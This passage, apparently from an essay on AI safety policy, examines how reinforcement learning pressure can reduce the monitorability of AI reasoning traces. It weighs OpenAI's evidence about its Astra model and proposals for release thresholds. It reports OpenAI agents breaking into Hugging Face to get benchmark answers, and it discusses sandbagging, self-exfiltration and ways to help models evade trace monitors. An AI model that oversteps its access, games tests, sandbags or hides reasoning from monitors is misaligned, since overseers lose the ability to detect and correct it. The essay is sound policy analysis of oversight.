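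Critics think the loss is more serious than this suggests. "This is an even bigger deal than Hugging Face," the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx told Axios, as Mills (2026) reports in *AI models are becoming unknowable*. She meant an incident earlier in the year, when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face to get the answers to a benchmark. OpenAI later said that its trace monitoring would probably have caught them if it had been running. If that is right, Astra weakens a safeguard that could have caught the break-in.

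*Suspicious Minds* (Winter and O'Keefe, 2026) takes the firmer position that advances in capability can't come at the expense of being able to scrutinise AI.

OpenAI's behavioural evidence also depends partly on monitoring. One example is the drop from 73 flags for Sol to 34 for Astra in the simulation of employees' tasks. If a monitor makes *f* correct flags and catches a share *d* of all cases, the number it misses is

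$$\text{missed} = f\,\frac{1-d}{d}$$

Suppose every flag was correct and the monitor caught 90% of Sol's cases, missing about eight. If it caught less than about 81% of Astra's, it would have missed more of Astra's cases than of Sol's, even with half as many flags. Astra would still have misbehaved much less often overall. Nobody knows the real catch rates, and this monitor saw actions as well as traces, so the drop in its catch rate may have been small. But a fall in flags is weaker evidence of better behavior when the model has also become harder to monitor.

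OpenAI's case is strongest for destructive acts, which leave visible evidence, and much weaker for sandbagging, which can look like an honest failure. The company admits that if Astra tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". Astra is only part of the reason, since the first layer of OpenAI's production monitor caught almost no sandbagging by either Astra or Sol on questions about dangerous knowledge.

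According to Mills, OpenAI says it didn't intend Astra to write out less of its reasoning. OpenAI is also quite confident that changes in architecture don't explain Astra's greater control over its trace. If OpenAI is right about this and about the graders, hiding traces from graders would not have prevented the decline. Only a rule about the result, such as a minimum monitorability score for release, would have applied.

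OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, seems to accept much of the critics' argument. He has warned against a race into unmonitorability, as Constantin reports, and told journalists that OpenAI was discussing "potential concrete standards" with outside organisations. An essay of his, summarised in the forum post *An Alien Mind Jakub Pachocki Warns Us*, calls for international coordination to enforce commitments to formal safety bars. One reason to want enforcement is that, as Davies and Bearman point out, a company may hesitate to make sacrifices for monitorability if it can't be sure that its rivals will do the same.

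### What a threshold could require

A safety case is a step-by-step argument that an AI system probably won't cause a catastrophe. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (Schulz, 2025) proposes one with two parts. The developer first shows that the model can't cause a catastrophe without reasoning in its trace, and then that monitors would catch any dangerous reasoning there. The trace doesn't have to be faithful in every respect, as long as the monitors can detect dangerous planning.

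Suppose the danger is that a model copies itself to an outside server. The developer would first test whether the model can do this without writing any reasoning, even in its answers, since it might reason there instead. The developer would then allow a trace and help the model hide its plans, for example by describing the monitor and suggesting ways to evade it. Schulz argues that a monitor used during wide deployment has to work even when the model gets every kind of help a prompt can give, because the model may come across published descriptions of these evasion methods.

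If this were a condition for release, a developer could release a model that failed either part only if it had a separate argument for the model's safety that didn't rely on the trace. The first part is harder to show for Astra, because it can do so much more without writing. AISI tested this ability in mathematics but didn't have time to finish its monitorability tests of Astra working as an agent, so its results don't establish what Astra could do in a cyberattack without a trace.

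Schulz's method has weaknesses too. A model could fail the tests on purpose. Enough reinforcement learning can also teach a model to evade a monitor completely, but nobody can yet rigorously compare the pressure in such an experiment with the pressure in ordinary training. Laboratories therefore can't simply define a threshold as a safe amount of pressure.

Davies and Bearman describe two other proposals that would make developers justify their choices more fully. Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues at Redwood Research want companies to report, with outside verification, the longest computation a model can do without readable intermediate steps. They also want each company to publish which architectures could damage monitorability and what evidence would rule out that damage. Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan, of Google DeepMind, would require developers to show that any move away from written reasoning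 doesn't make a model harder to monitor.

### The case against an absolute ban

A developer could adopt a rule that nothing in the trace may ever affect the reward. Staff can check compliance automatically, and nobody has to decide just before a release whether an exception is justified.

Korbak and colleagues argue against a promise this firm. They find it "plausible, though far from clear" that supervising the reasoning could substantially improve alignment, and they worry that researchers who protect traces unconditionally will miss methods that do so. For example, a model trained to consider whom an action might harm before taking it might really behave better. They would therefore accept a small loss of monitorability for a dramatic improvement in alignment.

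Whether the loss is small depends on what the monitor misses. If supervision halves serious misbehaviour but the share that the monitor catches falls from 90% to 80%, the number of undetected cases stays the same, because there are half as many cases but the monitor misses 20% of them instead of 10%. If the monitor catches less than 80%, more misbehaviour goes undetected than before.

A complete ban would also forbid some rewards that seem useful, such as DeepSeek's reward for sticking to one language and Bakker and Anwar's for informative traces. It is unclear whether the ban should cover limits on trace length.

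However, the large improvement in alignment is still hypothetical, while several experiments have already produced obfuscation. This is a good reason to make the ban the default for models that a company plans to release, and to require evidence for exceptions. A developer could train two separate copies of a model, one with a new kind of supervision and one without, and compare their behaviour on hidden tests that were not used in either reward. This would need an extra training run, and a small experiment might not predict what happens in a much larger model. Still, it would let researchers look for the benefits that Korbak and colleagues hope for without first risking the traces of a widely used model.
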